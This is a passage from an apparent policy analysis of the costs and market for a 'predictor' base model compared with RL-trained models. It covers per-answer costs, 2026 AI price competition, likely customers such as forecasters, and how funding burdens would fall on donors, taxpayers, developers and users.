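At the same price per token, the predictor costs four to eleven times as much per correct answer as the RL-trained model. At DeepSeek's price, a predictor making 22 attempts costs about the same as an expensive RL-trained model making one. That comparison favors the predictor, because a model in DeepSeek's price range would probably succeed less often on frontier-level problems. A service with few users would also struggle to match DeepSeek's price, which depends on keeping the chips busy.

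Zhang and colleagues' results on real competition problems are less favourable to the base model. At $40 per million tokens, the cost per correct answer is $6.93 for sixteen attempts by the base model and $1.35 for one attempt by the RL version.

If a person has to check the answers, the cost of tokens hardly matters. At $60 an hour, a three-minute check costs $3 per attempt. Finding one correct answer would then cost about $30 in labour on average with the predictor, compared with $3.33 with the RL-trained model.

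Repeated attempts at long tasks are expensive, even with an automatic checker. *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that Astra costs an average of $4.00 per task and Sol $1.01 on a broad set of tests run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. A predictor that needed ten attempts at $4 each would cost $40 per task, about 40 times as much as Sol.

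Forecasting is different because the user has no checker and wants one calibrated probability. At Astra's input price of $8 per million tokens, reading 20,000 tokens of documents costs 16 cents, and a one-word answer adds almost nothing. If a model reasons for 6,504 tokens before answering, the total is 42 cents. So the predictor could be cheaper here, if its quick answer is accurate enough.

### Would users pay extra?

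Competition in 2026 has made it hard to charge more without offering something better. The price of OpenAI's mid-priced Sol models fell from $30 per million output tokens in June to $10 in September. OpenAI also cut the price of its small Luna model by 80% in July. Woolf argues from OpenAI's own chart that without this cut, Luna would have offered less quality for the money than DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An American rule might well not cover DeepSeek, and competition from exempt rivals can limit what covered developers charge.

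Customers can switch models easily. Woolf describes doing so in a coding tool as flipping a setting. Many companies are also watching their AI bills closely. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget early in the year, according to Entrepreneur's *A Price War Is Brewing Between OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Semafor's *AI price war begins* reports that some companies save up to 95% by using open models for most work and the most capable models for complex tasks.

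Low prices per token don't always mean low bills, though. The Indian Express' *OpenAI slashes prices for Luna and Terra AI models* notes that the cost of completing a task has been rising even as token prices fall. Buyers who look at the cost of a finished task would be especially wary of a predictor that needs ten attempts to complete one.

Developers may also have profit left to absorb a new cost, even after cutting prices. Anthropic kept an estimated 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026, and it attributes its September price cuts partly to better efficiency. Semafor put the price of Anthropic's Fable model at roughly 50 times DeepSeek V4's per token, yet Anthropic's revenue continued to grow. Customers pay a large premium for capability, but they are unlikely to pay one for a predictor that is worse at the coding and office work they mostly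 buy, especially since they get the safety benefit whether or not they pay.

Forecasters are the most promising customers. Suppose an insurer makes 1,000 forecasts a year, each guiding a $100,000 decision, and better calibration improves each decision by 0.1% of the amount at stake. The predictor would be worth $100 per forecast, or $100,000 a year, far more than the cost of the tokens. About 220 such customers could pay for the $22 million model, but the $1.5 billion model would need 15,000. Customers would pay only for the improvement over the best alternative, which might be a model trained with RL and a proper scoring rule.

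**Researchers** who study base models can't use a finished model instead, but most of them would have to pay out of grants.

**High-stakes advisers**, such as doctors, lawyers and government analysts, might pay for honest confidence estimates. Price matters less to them because a wrong answer can cost far more than any model. But they also need accurate answers to long, complicated questions, and large developers already serve this market. OpenAI sells a version of Astra configured for lawyers, which scores higher than the standard model on a test of legal assignments. A predictor might work better as a second opinion on such a model's conclusions than as a replacement for it.

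**Software companies and customer-service departments** would probably switch to another supplier if a developer raised its prices to fund a predictor. DoorDash and Airbnb already use Chinese models, according to Realtid's *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic*. The largest buyers can also bargain, since Anthropic's top five customers provide about a quarter of its revenue. Nearly half of its revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell competing models and could steer customers toward them.

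### Donors, taxpayers, developers and users

Only developers could pay to match the frontier for several years, and their cheapest way to do so would be to keep models they already train. The table compares this with the donor and public budgets from the previous section.

| Payer | What it can afford | Where the burden lands |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | A V4-Pro-sized run each year; $300–500 million a year only with the OpenAI Foundation's help | Other causes the donors would have funded, including other AI safety research |
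| Taxpayers | Flat spending of $300–500 million a year; following a year behind if several rich countries share the cost | Taxpayers, and scientists who lose time on public supercomputers |
| Developers | An existing base model at almost no cost; a clean frontier run for about 2–6% of revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI | Shareholders and the lab's other research, with a small part reaching users; smaller developers suffer most if the rule covers them |
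| Users | A $22 million model through subscriptions; very unlikely a $1.5 billion one | Forecasters and others with few alternatives, because most other customers would switch |
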